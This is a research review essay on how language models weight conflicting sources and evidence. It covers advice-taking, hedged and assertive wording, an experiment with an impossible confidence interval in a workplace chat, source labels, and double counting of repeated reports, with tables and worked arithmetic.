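Kumaran and colleagues hid the model's first answer in half of the prompts because seeing it changed the result. Across all kinds of advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. The more capable o1-preview also changed its answer more often when the first answer was hidden, with overall rates of 42.6% and 18.1%.

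Showing Gemma 3 12B its own first answer raised its confidence by about 0.21, even when the adviser's answer was blank. This increase is a mistake, because the first answer only repeats the model's prior.

In the table above, this boost nearly cancels the two Gemma models' overreaction to contrary advice, so their confidence is close to the ideal on average. It does not do so in GPT-4o, which switched its answer after contrary advice in 87.9% of trials when its first answer was hidden and 83.8% when it was visible. A researcher who tested only prompts with a visible answer might wrongly conclude that the Gemma models weight advice about correctly, because the two errors offset each other.

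Further experiments by Kumaran and colleagues narrowed down the cause of the bias. To test whether the models were simply copying the visible answer, they asked which of two numbers was even and replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. The model then changed the answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer. To test whether text in the prompt was outweighing knowledge from training, they used invented cities and listed all the latitudes in the prompt. The bias was about as large as before.

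In the last of these experiments, the prompt attributed the first answer to a different language model of similar size. The bias disappeared, and the model changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This is close to the reverse of correct weighting, because another model's answer is at least partly independent evidence and deserves some weight even if its accuracy is unknown, while the model's own answer deserves no weight beyond the prior.

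*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar effect in six open-weight models, which assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced the model's overconfidence. These results suggest that if someone asks a model to estimate car ownership and then pastes in three documents, the model may give its first estimate more weight than it would if the documents had come with the question. None of these studies tested this with numerical estimates.

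### Confidence stated in words

Authors rarely state how often they are right. They more often write that something "might be" or is "definitely" true, or that they heard it somewhere. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested 19 such ways of stating a false claim, such as that London is the capital of France. They analysed the answers of 16 open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters. A model counted as persuaded only if it accepted the false answer and rejected the true one in two yes-or-no questions.

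Statements with "might be" or of the form "My brother believes" were significantly less persuasive than the average wording, as one would hope. The significantly more persuasive wordings included formal language, commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", and sentences addressed to a small child, but not "definitely". Wording a claim for a small child is no evidence that it is accurate, so models were responding to more than reliability. Du and colleagues left out facts whose answers were entirely numerical.

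Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured probabilities instead of choices and included more recent models. A model might first judge how likely it is that rain has fallen, given wet ground and people with umbrellas, and then learn of a water festival nearby. Jhang introduced the new information with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The 15 set-ups covered models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In all of them, the probability moved an average of 16 to 29 percentage points in the right direction. In 13 of them, it moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less after "Someone said that". The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B.

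A lower weight would make the probability move less. However, in the seven set-ups for which Jhang reports direction, hearsay also made the probability move the wrong way more often. A lower weight can't reverse the movement, so "Someone said that" must sometimes change how a model interprets the sentence.

Assertive wording had much larger effects when the claim was a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), one model was given a misleading note before it answered. Changing the note from hedged to assertive raised the error rate by 16 percentage points, or by 27 if the note also gave a false reason. All seven models in *AfriSyCo* (2026) chose a suggested answer more often when the prompt asserted it. The average increase was 20, 29 or 43 points, depending on which of three phrasings was used, so the effect can't reflect a fixed weight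 for confidence.

Labels on a claim may also influence a model more than speakers' descriptions of their own certainty. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) reports that changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" altered a Qwen model's behaviour by only about 0.01. Other signs of authority, including the contrast between "definitely" and "unverified rumor", had clear effects.

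The answer can also depend on how a researcher measures a model's confidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) gave models evidence of varying strength. Stronger evidence generally raised the confidence they stated in words and the consistency of their repeated answers. But GPT-4o's token probabilities did not properly reflect how credible the source was or how specific the evidence was, and evidence with little detail from a source of low credibility sometimes made answers more accurate. It can likewise be unclear how much a careful reader should discount a source that shows signs of unreliability, such as the missing readings in the experiment by Carletti and colleagues.

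### When stated confidence deserves weight

None of the experiments on wording can show whether models adjust by the right amount, because the word "definitely" has no single correct weight, unlike advice from someone with a known accuracy of 80%. The word deserves extra weight only if people who use it are right more often than people who don't, and a model reading a single document has no record of whether they are.

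When the source is a language model, its stated confidence may be a poor guide to its accuracy. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that the confidence models report in words reflects how ready they are to commit to an answer. The probabilities they assign to the answers, which readers usually don't see, are more closely related to whether those answers are correct.

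*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) examines confidence scores in systems where several models discuss a question and revise their answers. It describes how a model may give a high score to a wrong answer, and how the models that read the score may ignore it or respond to it inappropriately. The paper proposes rewarding models in training both for giving scores that match their accuracy and for making good use of the scores they receive. Training models only to follow the scores would make their answers worse wherever the scores were wrong.

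## Four sources and an impossible confidence interval

Anyone who weights figures by their standard errors must first decide whether to believe those standard errors. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, June 2026) is the most direct test of whether language models check that reported statistics are believable. Pradhan and Goley gave six models four conflicting figures for the same quantity, asked for one estimate, and varied how one of the sources described its work. In some versions, that source reported impossible statistics.

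### A chat thread with four figures

The model plays an assistant in a workplace chat. In one version, an investment team wants to know a company's customer retention rate. A partner offers a guess, a colleague passes on a bank's figure, and an in-house analyst, the focal source, reports a result. The colleague then adds a figure from one of the company's business contacts. The partner asks the assistant for its best estimate, and the assistant must give a single number and briefly explain how it weighted the sources.

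The second thread is about the return on an advertising campaign, as a multiple of the money spent. The third is about the percentage of people in a county who have a certain infection. Each source gives one of two figures:

| Source | Customer retention | Advertising return | Infection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house analyst (focal) | 75% or 49% | 4.2 or 2.2 | 2.0% or 10.5% |
| Person in charge | 85% or 45% | 4.8 or 1.6 | 2.5% or 9.0% |
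| Institution | 82% or 48% | 4.5 or 2.0 | 3.0% or 8.5% |
| Outside contact | 80% or 45% | 3.9 or 2.5 | 2.8% or 8.0% |

The analyst presents the figure in one of six ways. In the retention thread, these are:

| Version | What the analyst says about the 75% |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | It comes from a model of customer losses |
| Suitable method | The model used 18 months of records on 2,400 accounts, with a correction for comparing several groups of customers |
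| Suitable method, valid statistics | The same, with a 95% confidence interval of 72 to 78% |
| Suitable method, impossible statistics | The same, with an interval of 74.97 to 75.03% and a p-value of 0.0000001 |
| Unsuitable method | The analysis used a technical procedure that doesn't fit the task |
| Unsuitable method, with statistics | The same, with a measure of how well the procedure fitted the data |

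Pradhan and Goley combined these six versions with 24 patterns of high and low figures, including patterns in which the person in charge gives no figure. They also varied which of the other three sources came with a remark about a possible conflict of interest (8 combinations) and whether the person in charge sounded senior (2 options). That makes 6 × 24 × 8 × 2 = 2,304 conditions for each thread. They ran every condition 20 times, so each model gave about 46,000 answers per thread.

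The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. In the main experiment, all six wrote a reasoning trace before answering.

### Why the interval is impossible

If 75% of 2,400 accounts stay, the standard error of that percentage is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) = 0.0088,

or 0.88 percentage points. The 95% interval should therefore run from about 73.3 to 76.7%. The analyst's interval extends only 0.03 points either side of the figure, which makes it 58 times too narrow. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, an interval that narrow would need about 8 million accounts. A single account out of 2,400 is 0.042 percentage points, so the whole interval is less than one and a half accounts wide.

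The valid interval of 72 to 78% is a little wider than the simple formula gives, which is reasonable for a model with several groups of customers. The impossible interval is 100 times narrower, so a reader who believed it and used inverse-variance weighting would give the analyst 10,000 times as much weight relative to each of the other sources. A reader who noticed that it was impossible would disregard it and perhaps trust the analyst less.

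The flaws in the other two threads are harder to find, and less certain. The advertising analyst compared 14 regional markets, some with the campaign and some without. One way to test the result is to compare the actual split with every other possible split. There are 3,432 ways to divide 14 markets into two groups of seven, so this test can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or 0.00029. The p-value in the impossible version is 0.00003. But the analyst doesn't say which test they used. The interval of 3.1 to 5.3 implies a standard error of about 0.56, which puts the estimate of 4.2 about 5.7 standard errors above the break-even return of 1. An ordinary test would give a p-value of about 0.00000001. By that standard, the "valid" p-value of 0.006 fits the interval even less well than the "impossible" one.

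In the infection thread, the impossible version changes a correlation from 0.71 to 0.97. Random error in two measurements limits how strongly they can correlate, and Pradhan and Goley put the limit for wastewater and clinical data at about 0.75. But they also cite published correlations of up to 0.87, which exceed that limit, so a correlation of 0.97 is suspicious but probably not impossible.

### What changed the estimates

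When the analyst disagreed with all three other sources, describing a suitable method with valid statistics raised the Source Preference Index by an average of 0.445 compared with the bare claim. The increase ranged from 0.24 in Qwen to 0.67 in OLMo. The description brought the average estimate most of the way to the analyst's figure. For example, if the analyst gives 75 and the others give 45, 48 and 45, an increase of 0.445 raises the estimate by 13 points.

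Describing an unsuitable method had little effect, so the models were not simply responding to technical vocabulary. In the retention and advertising threads, the description of the unsuitable method had a higher proportion of technical terms than that of the suitable one. But it left out much of the detail about the data, so the models may have responded to that detail rather than to whether the method suited the task.

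Across the three threads, impossible statistics had about 74% as much extra influence as valid ones. In the three Claude models and Qwen, the index differed by no more than 0.03 between the valid and impossible versions. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the models give impossible confidence intervals the same weight as valid ones.

Their results for separate threads don't fully support that conclusion. For each source, they calculated how much the average estimate changed when the source switched between its two figures. They then expressed the analyst's effect as a share of the total for all four sources. The next table averages these shares over the six models.

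| Analyst's claim | Retention | Advertising | Infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | 23% | 39% | 37% |
| Suitable method | 42% | 64% | 65% |
| Suitable method, valid statistics | 60% | 77% | 74% |
| Suitable method, impossible statistics | 47% | 79% | 79% |
| Unsuitable method, with or without statistics | 29–31% | 37–41% | 47–50% |
| *Share if all four weights were equal* | *19%* | *22%* | *33%* |

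The correct comparison is in the last row, not the 25% that Pradhan and Goley take as the equal share. In the retention thread, the analyst's two figures are 26 points apart and the partner's are 40 points apart, so the partner's figures would change the estimate more even if both sources had the same weight.

In the advertising and infection threads, the analyst had slightly more influence with the impossible statistics than with the valid ones. In the retention thread, the analyst lost most of the influence that valid statistics had added. This is the only thread with an impossible confidence interval, and the only one in which the numbers alone reveal the flaw. The results for each model are clearer still:

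| Model (retention thread) | Suitable method, no statistics | Valid interval | Impossible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 35% | 65% | 51% |

On average, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gave the analyst about as much influence with the impossible interval as with no interval. That is a sensible response to a statistic that cannot be right, although a stricter reader might have penalised the analyst for reporting it. Haiku, Qwen and OLMo still gave the analyst extra influence for the impossible interval.

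These shares cover all patterns of agreement, while the main results are for an analyst who disagrees with everyone. But a separate experiment with a lone analyst shows the same difference between threads. Pradhan and Goley asked the models to name the source they would rely on least, without giving an estimate. When the analyst reported the valid retention interval, Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.5 never named the analyst. When the interval was impossible, they named the analyst in 31%, 18% and 8% of trials, respectively. In the other two threads, the impossible statistics barely changed how often these models named the analyst.

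The other variations had little effect on the index. Making the person in charge sound senior changed it by 0.000 on average, and remarks about conflicts of interest changed it by 0.018. The second figure is hard to interpret, because a remark about the analyst should lower the index and a remark about another source should raise it. Some remarks could also improve a source's reputation, such as the remark that the analyst's model had predicted an earlier surge in infections two weeks before the official system detected it.

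### Suspicion without a discount

Pradhan and Goley also showed the models the analyst's message on its own and asked them to review it for statistical problems. The models could often identify the exact flaw. Opus 4.5 calculated the correct interval for the retention figure and estimated that the reported one was roughly 50 times too narrow. Sonnet 4.5's estimate was about 30 times. Success varied greatly between the threads, as expected, since one flaw is visible in the numbers and the others take specialist knowledge to spot.

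All six models also criticised every valid claim, so Pradhan and Goley counted a success only when the review named the specific flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the reviews and agreed with a human on 95 out of 100. In the other five, the human accepted a detection that Claude had rejected, so the success rates are probably slightly too low.

In the chat thread, a model could notice the same flaw and still rely on the analyst. In one retention trial, the analyst reported 49% with an impossibly narrow interval, and the other sources gave 85, 82 and 80. Sonnet 4.5 described the interval as suspicious, then estimated 52 to 55%. The other sources average 82.3, so an estimate of 52 has an SPI of

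(52 − 82.3) / (49 − 82.3) = 0.91,

and an estimate of 55 has an SPI of 0.82. An equal average of the four figures would have been 74.

In an infection trial, the analyst gave 10.5% and the other sources gave between 2.5 and 3.0%. Opus 4.5 wrote that the correlation of 0.97 might be a sign that the analyst's model was overfitted to chance features of its data, but later cited the same correlation as a strength and answered 8.5%, an SPI of 0.74. In a retention trial, Qwen wrote that the analyst's confidence interval seemed almost too precise, but then assumed it was correct and repeated the analyst's estimate of 75%.

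Pradhan and Goley call this detection without discounting. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 label the reasoning traces of five models (GPT-5.4 doesn't provide its traces), and a human checked 100 traces drawn at random from all versions of the thread. By the human's count, the model endorsed the analyst in 87, questioned the analyst in 24 and discounted the analyst in 6. So even when a model raised a doubt, it usually didn't discount the source. Haiku's labels for questioning are not very reliable, because only 13 of the 21 traces it gave that label were among the human's 24.

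In other experiments, models also noticed problems without acting on them, though these experiments measured answers or conclusions instead of numerical weights. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gave models short cases that ended in a claim about cause and effect. Some claims had a flaw, such as a third factor that might explain both the supposed cause and the effect. Five models detected the flaw in 77 to 91% of cases, yet they ignored it in their final answers in about half of all cases.

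*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) compared 24 models with expert reviews of medical studies. The models were no more sceptical of studies with design flaws. Given the same studies as the experts, leading models of the time reached a different conclusion in at least 37% of cases.

A model may also answer without telling the user about conflicting information. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), every prompt contained information that conflicted with what the model had learned in training, but only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and two open-weight models mentioned it substantially more often in their reasoning than in their explanation to the user.

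Pradhan and Goley suggest that training explains why models respond more to the description of a method than to its numbers. In published writing, a detailed and appropriate method is a fairly good sign of quality. Published statistics are nearly always consistent with each other, so a model sees few examples where it would have to reject a source because its numbers are impossible. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

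People make similar mistakes. Eriksson reported in 2012 that readers with postgraduate degrees rated a research summary higher when it contained an irrelevant equation, although readers trained in mathematics, science or technology did not. An exact figure can also make its source seem more confident, which misleads readers when the source has exaggerated the figure's precision, as with the impossible interval.

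### Prompts as a remedy

If a model can find the flaw when asked, an obvious remedy is to ask. Pradhan and Goley tried adding three instructions to the original prompt:

- The general instruction told the model to think carefully and evaluate all the sources critically.
- The statistical instruction told it to check that each source's statistics were consistent, and to flag any that were not.
- The checklist told it to check whether the precision fitted the sample size, whether any correlation was too high for that kind of data, and whether the method suited the study. It also told the model to give less weight to any source that failed a check, however authoritative it sounded.

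None of them worked as intended. They changed how much the models trusted the analyst overall, but didn't make the models discount impossible statistics specifically. Even the checklist, which named every type of flaw in the experiment, led to what Pradhan and Goley describe as blanket scepticism.

Some of that scepticism may have been justified. A model that carefully followed the checklist in the advertising thread could have objected to the valid version, because that version's p-value does not fit its interval. Valid statistics without this inconsistency would test the prompts more fairly. The finding that reviewers criticised every valid claim has the same weakness, since some of those criticisms may have been correct.

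*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) also reports that instructions helped models detect contradictory evidence, but that the effects on their answers varied between models and were often harmful.

A model could also review each source separately before anyone combines the figures. This would use the ability that the models showed in the isolated test, but false alarms could limit its usefulness. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) had newer models judge news passages one at a time, and the models flagged 98% of the fabricated passages but also 46% of the genuine ones. For an interval around a percentage, ordinary software could do the check instead, using only the percentage, the sample size and the reported interval. It would not flag a valid claim just because someone asked for criticism.

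### What happens inside the models

Pradhan and Goley also looked for the difference between valid and impossible statistics in the models' internal signals, using simple detectors called probes. To build a probe, they averaged the signals a model produced while reading threads with valid statistics, did the same for threads with impossible ones, and took the difference between the two averages. They could then test which group a new thread's signals were closer to.

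They built each probe on one thread and tested it on another. The score is the chance that the probe correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair, one from each group, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probes built to tell suitable methods from unsuitable ones scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. Those built to tell valid statistics from impossible ones scored only 0.52 and 0.56, and a more flexible probe did no better.

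The method probes still worked after Pradhan and Goley removed the signals associated with message length and technical terms, so the probes were not just detecting those features. But the signal weakened as the models reasoned, and the scores fell to 0.64 in Qwen and 0.71 in OLMo after the reasoning trace.

The low scores for statistics are weaker evidence than they seem. A very narrow interval, a very low p-value and a very high correlation have little in common, so there is no obvious reason why a probe built on one would detect another. Within the retention thread, a probe separated valid from impossible statistics in OLMo almost perfectly, with a score of 0.995, though it may have detected the unusual digits rather than the impossibility. The low scores show that these probes found no general signal for invalid statistics in the models, but a model could still recognise one kind of flaw.

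The second method, causal tracing, tests which signals affect the answer. Pradhan and Goley disrupted the estimate by adding random noise to the words the analyst used to describe the method and statistics. They then restored the original signals in one layer at a time and measured how much of the original estimate came back. They did this in Qwen for all three threads and in OLMo for the retention thread.

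In Qwen, restoring the analyst's words had a strong effect in the earlier layers. From about layer 50 of 64, the signals at the point just before the model's answer mattered more. The pattern was nearly the same for valid and impossible statistics. The analyst's description had a large effect when the analyst was alone, and almost none when most of the other sources agreed with the analyst.

Pradhan and Goley made these measurements with the models answering without reasoning first, and they used the expected first digit of the answer as a proxy for the whole estimate. This proxy works reasonably well for retention, where 75 begins with a higher digit than 46, but badly for the infection rate, where 10.5 begins with a lower digit than 2.8. The tracing is therefore most convincing for the retention thread, and it can't show what happens during a long reasoning trace.

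When Pradhan and Goley ran the three Claude models and Qwen with reasoning switched off, the models still distinguished poorly between valid and impossible statistics, averaged across the three threads. Reasoning increased the effect of a described method from 0.11 to 0.24 in Qwen and slightly in Sonnet and Opus.

### How much weight the analyst deserved

Giving the analyst a high weight is not in itself a mistake, because the analyst is the only source who ever describes a method. In the retention thread, the partner is guessing, and the other two figures are second-hand and unexplained. A reader could reasonably suppose that the analyst's figure is the most accurate, even after rejecting the interval.

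In one trial, Sonnet 4.5 estimated 52 to 55%. If the other three sources each had a standard error of 10 points and all the errors were independent, inverse-variance weighting would give an estimate in that range when the analyst's real standard error was between about 2 and 3 points. Sampling 2,400 accounts would alone produce a standard error of 1 point, so 2 to 3 points includes a fair allowance for other errors. Under the same assumptions, if the analyst's standard error were 5 points, the analyst's weight would fall to 0.57 and the correct estimate would be 63%.

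The interval might also be a reporting mistake that doesn't affect the figure. The analyst may have misplaced a decimal point or copied the wrong line from a program. The 2,400 accounts may even be all the customers the company has. In that case, the retention rate for the period is a simple count with no sampling error, and the analyst had no need to give an interval. In one trace, Sonnet 4.5 described the analyst's figure as covering the full customer base.

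There is also a reason to give the analyst less weight. The other three sources agree within 5 points and differ from the analyst by more than 30, which suggests that someone made a large error or used a different definition. The impossible interval makes it more likely that the analyst did. The company in the thread is fictional and has no true retention rate, so the experiment can't show which estimate is most accurate, only whether a model changes its estimate when it should. Comparing the impossible interval with no interval is more informative here than comparing it with the valid one, because the no-interval case shows what a model would estimate if it ignored the interval.

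The SPI's equal treatment of the other three sources causes little trouble in the retention and infection threads, where those sources nearly agree whenever the analyst is the outlier, but it matters more in the advertising thread. If the analyst reports a return of 4.2 and the others report 1.6, 2.0 and 2.5, a model that ignored the analyst and copied the 2.5 would still have an SPI of 0.22. Comparing two versions of the same thread reduces this problem only if the model treats the other three sources the same way in both.

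The set-up limits the conclusions in other ways. The sources always speak in the same order, and only the analyst's description varies, so the experiment can't show how a model would choose between two sources that both describe a method. The prompt says the assistant's job is to help the team aggregate estimates, which may encourage it to accept the figures it receives. Although the models gave hundreds of thousands of answers, the study includes only three kinds of impossible statistic. Running each condition 20 times makes the averages for those three more precise, but it gives little evidence of how models would respond to other kinds.

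No one seems to have repeated the experiment on newer models, but the results give some reason to expect that they would behave differently. In the retention thread, the models that came closest to ignoring the impossible interval included Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, which were among the most capable of the six. Training also had a small effect in OLMo. After the first stage of training as an assistant, the index was only 0.02 higher for valid statistics than for impossible ones, which could have been chance. After the last stage, the difference was 0.06, still small but statistically detectable.

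## Source labels and repeated figures

In Pradhan and Goley's chat thread, one source explained its method. A reader of search results often has less information, perhaps only the publisher's name and the number of other pages that repeat the figure. Both can be evidence of accuracy. A statistics office probably counts cars better than an anonymous account, and three surveys that agree are better evidence than one. But a label is only a rough guide, and several pages may have copied their figure from the same place.

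### Governments, newspapers and anonymous accounts

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how labels affect 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma-3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They asked about invented people, buildings, products and events, so the models could not know the answers from training. Each prompt contained two tables that differed in one detail, and the model had to choose between the two versions. For example, one table gave Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987.

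Schuster and colleagues also invented the sources. A government agency might be called the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, and a social media account might be called @AthleticStub3286. Newspapers had typical names that included fictional places, and individuals had common American names.

They measured preference as

probability of answer A with labels − probability of answer A without labels.

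If a model gives value A a probability of 50% without source labels, and 62% when A comes from a government and value B from a newspaper, its preference for the government is 12 percentage points. Subtracting the unlabeled probability removes any bias the model has toward one of the two values. The tables were shown in both orders to control for position.

All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". The combined ranking put governments first and newspapers second, with individuals and social media accounts last. Eleven of the 13 models placed both governments and newspapers above both individuals and social media accounts. The preferences were not always strong. In Gemma-3-4B, having a source mattered much more than which source it was, since a government label gained 29.4 points against no source but only 3.4 against a social media account.

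Models also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and accounts with more followers. The circulation effect disappeared when Schuster and colleagues presented the same figure as an article's ID number, so the models were not just responding to large numbers. A person's age, gender and academic title had only weak effects.

The details in dispute included numbers such as budgets and seating capacities, which the researchers changed by up to 20%. A building with 250 seats in one table might have 230 or 280 in the other. The researchers give no separate results for numbers, so we don't know whether the ranking is the same for numbers as for professions or eye colours. The models also had to choose one of the two values, so the results don't show how much weight a model would give a source's figure in an estimate.

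When asked which of two sources was more credible, without any facts to judge, models mostly favored the same source as when they chose between facts, and favored it more strongly. But in 38 of 195 comparisons, they favored the other source.

### Experts, friends and familiar names

An expert label can make a model follow a wrong answer. Bajaj and Tiganj told four models that nine others had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. On a reading test, the models followed a wrong answer in 36.5% of cases when the nine were described as experts and in 16.0% when they were described as other language models. The models got 10 to 12% of these questions wrong without any advice, so advice from other models had little effect, and advice from friends had about the same effect.

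Nine wrong answers moved Llama 3.3 70B's log-odds by an average of 7.97 when they were attributed to experts, 3.70 when attributed to other models and 2.31 when attributed to friends. If the nine advisers were independent, these shifts would be correct for advisers who are each right 71%, 60% and 56% of the time, respectively. Those rates are not unreasonable, but the prompt didn't say whether the advisers were independent. If eight of the experts had repeated the first one's answer, a shift of 7.97 would be correct only if the first expert was right more than 99.9% of the time.

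When a source has a real name, a model can use what it has learned about that source. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories or research papers that had the same meaning but different source labels, and asked which was better. Some preferences were sensible. Models chose the medical journal NEJM in 96% of comparisons when the papers were about health, but in only 19% when they were about computer vision.

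Other source preferences were harder to justify. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it was identified by name and 53% when it was identified by its X handle. Some models favoured news sources with more followers and others favoured those with fewer, whereas every model in the study by Schuster and colleagues favoured the more popular source. Schuster and colleagues asked which fact was correct, while Khan and colleagues asked about quality. Khan and colleagues also found that telling models to disregard the source was largely ineffective.

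A source's track record is better evidence of its reliability than its name. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) gave models two sources that contradicted each other, along with how often each had been right before, and then swapped the two records. GPT-6 Sol changed its choice every time. The swap changed the choices of Kimi-K2.6 by 88 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7 by 33, GPT-5.4 by 6 and Qwen3.8-27B by 0. Yet all five could identify the source with the better record at least 98% of the time. As with the impossible confidence interval, a model may recognise a relevant fact without using it.

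### What repetition is worth

Suppose a government office estimates car ownership at 40% with a standard error of 2 points, and a social media account gives 52% with a standard error of 6. Inverse-variance weighting gives the account a weight of 0.1, and the combined estimate is 41.2%. If nine such accounts independently arrive at 52%, their total weight should equal the office's, and the estimate rises to 46%. But if eight of them copied the ninth, the estimate should stay at 41.2%.

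A model can be right to favor many weak sources over one strong source, but it should give nine independent reports more weight than one report repeated nine times.

Many real cases fall between the two, because sources often share some of their errors. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculate how much evidence three agreeing reports provide when each answers a yes-or-no question and is right 65% of the time. The last column below is derived from their values, assuming both answers were equally likely beforehand.

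| Correlation between the reports' errors | Number of independent reports they are worth | Probability that they are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

The formula given earlier for numerical sources with correlated errors produces slightly higher values in the middle two rows, 1.88 and 1.36.

### A second copy or a second source

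Schuster and colleagues tested repetition by setting one government table against tables from social media accounts, the weakest type of source. In one version, they named two accounts at the top of a single table. In another, they showed the same account's table twice. In the last, they gave two accounts separate tables with identical contents. The table below shows how much each version changed the models' preference, compared with a single table from one account.

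| Version | Adds a source | Repeats the text | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, one table | Yes | No | 6.2 |
| One account, same table twice | No | Yes | 30.0 |
| Two accounts, one table each | Yes | Yes | 33.9 |

Showing the same table twice adds no evidence, but it had about five times the effect of adding a second account. Repeating the table reversed the ranking in every model except Llama-3.1-70B, placing the social media account above the government. With two accounts and two tables, the ranking reversed in all 13 models. Kurfalı and Östling had likewise found that models were more likely to choose a statement that appeared more often in a long document.

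The weak response to a second account is easier to defend, because two anonymous accounts that give the same date may have copied each other, and a different username is poor evidence that they didn't. The response to a second copy from the same account has no similar defence. The true response to a second account may be even weaker than 6.2 points, because the researchers averaged the sizes of the changes and ignored their direction.

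Exact copies are easy for software to remove, but paraphrases are not. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) compared distinct documents with paraphrases of a single document, using GroupQA, a set of 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions with about nine web documents each. Naphade gave a model up to ten documents of one kind or the other, all opposing its initial answer.

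| Model | Changed its answer after distinct documents | Changed its answer after paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

The rates come from 200 questions, so the smaller differences could be chance, but all four are in the same direction. A language model wrote the paraphrases, so they may have been more persuasive because they were clearer than the web extracts. But if clarity were the whole explanation, a single paraphrase should also have been more persuasive than a single web document. In Llama-3.1-70B, distinct documents were more persuasive when there were only one or two, and paraphrases overtook them as the number grew, which looks more like an effect of repetition.

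The effect was weaker when the model had first read one document on each side. Llama-3.1-70B then responded more to distinct documents than to paraphrases, though paraphrases still had more influence in some tests of the smaller models. This setup is closer to a case of conflicting figures, where each side has at least one source.

### When the prompt says which reports share a source

A model may overcount copied reports because it fails to identify them as copies, or it may identify them and overcount them anyway. Shao and colleagues ruled out the first explanation by stating the dependence in the prompt. Each prompt described two sources with three reports apiece, and gave the accuracy of a report and the correlation between reports from the same source. The model had to give the probability that the answer was yes, which the researchers could compare with the exact Bayesian probability.

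Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.001 of the exact answer in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. They counted three copies of a report as one report and three independent reports as three. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three copies the weight of 2.9 independent reports. GPT-6 Luna mostly stayed too close to the stated prior. The two accurate models could reason before answering, while Haiku and Luna had reasoning switched off, so the difference may come from reasoning as much as from general ability.

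Shao and colleagues also tested compressed versions of Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-3-27B, two of the models in the study by Schuster and colleagues. Qwen gave three copies of a report as much weight as 3.4 independent reports, and Gemma gave them as much as 5.5. Both weights exceed three, so the models' susceptibility to repeated tables is probably not just a failure to notice that the source was the same.

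The strong models did less well when the prompt described the dependence in words instead of numbers. Opus 5.5 matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435, down from all 998 for both. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because the exact answer depends on the missing numbers. Opus 5.5 still came close on average, giving three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.3 the weight of 1.86 independent ones, when the correct value was 1.70.

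Zhang, Jiang and Lu tested the effect of source independence using short stories in which several speakers either had made separate observations or were all relaying the same one. Switching between the two versions changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than 1. GPT-6 Sol may still have given independence some weight, but it followed the sources' track records so consistently that independence may never have been decisive.

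In all these tests, the prompt identified which sources had copied which. Web pages often don't include this information, so a model reading them would first have to work it out.

### Two remedies for repetition

Telling models to assess the credibility of each source reduced the effect of repetition in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. They therefore also trained Gemma-3-4B to ignore repetition. They kept one copy of the model fixed, as the "teacher", and adjusted another, the "student". The training prompts came in pairs that were identical except that one showed one of its tables twice. The training rewarded the student for two things:

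- On the prompt without repetition, it should give the same probabilities as the teacher, which preserves the original preferences between sources.
- On the prompt with repetition, its probabilities should not shift because of the extra copy.

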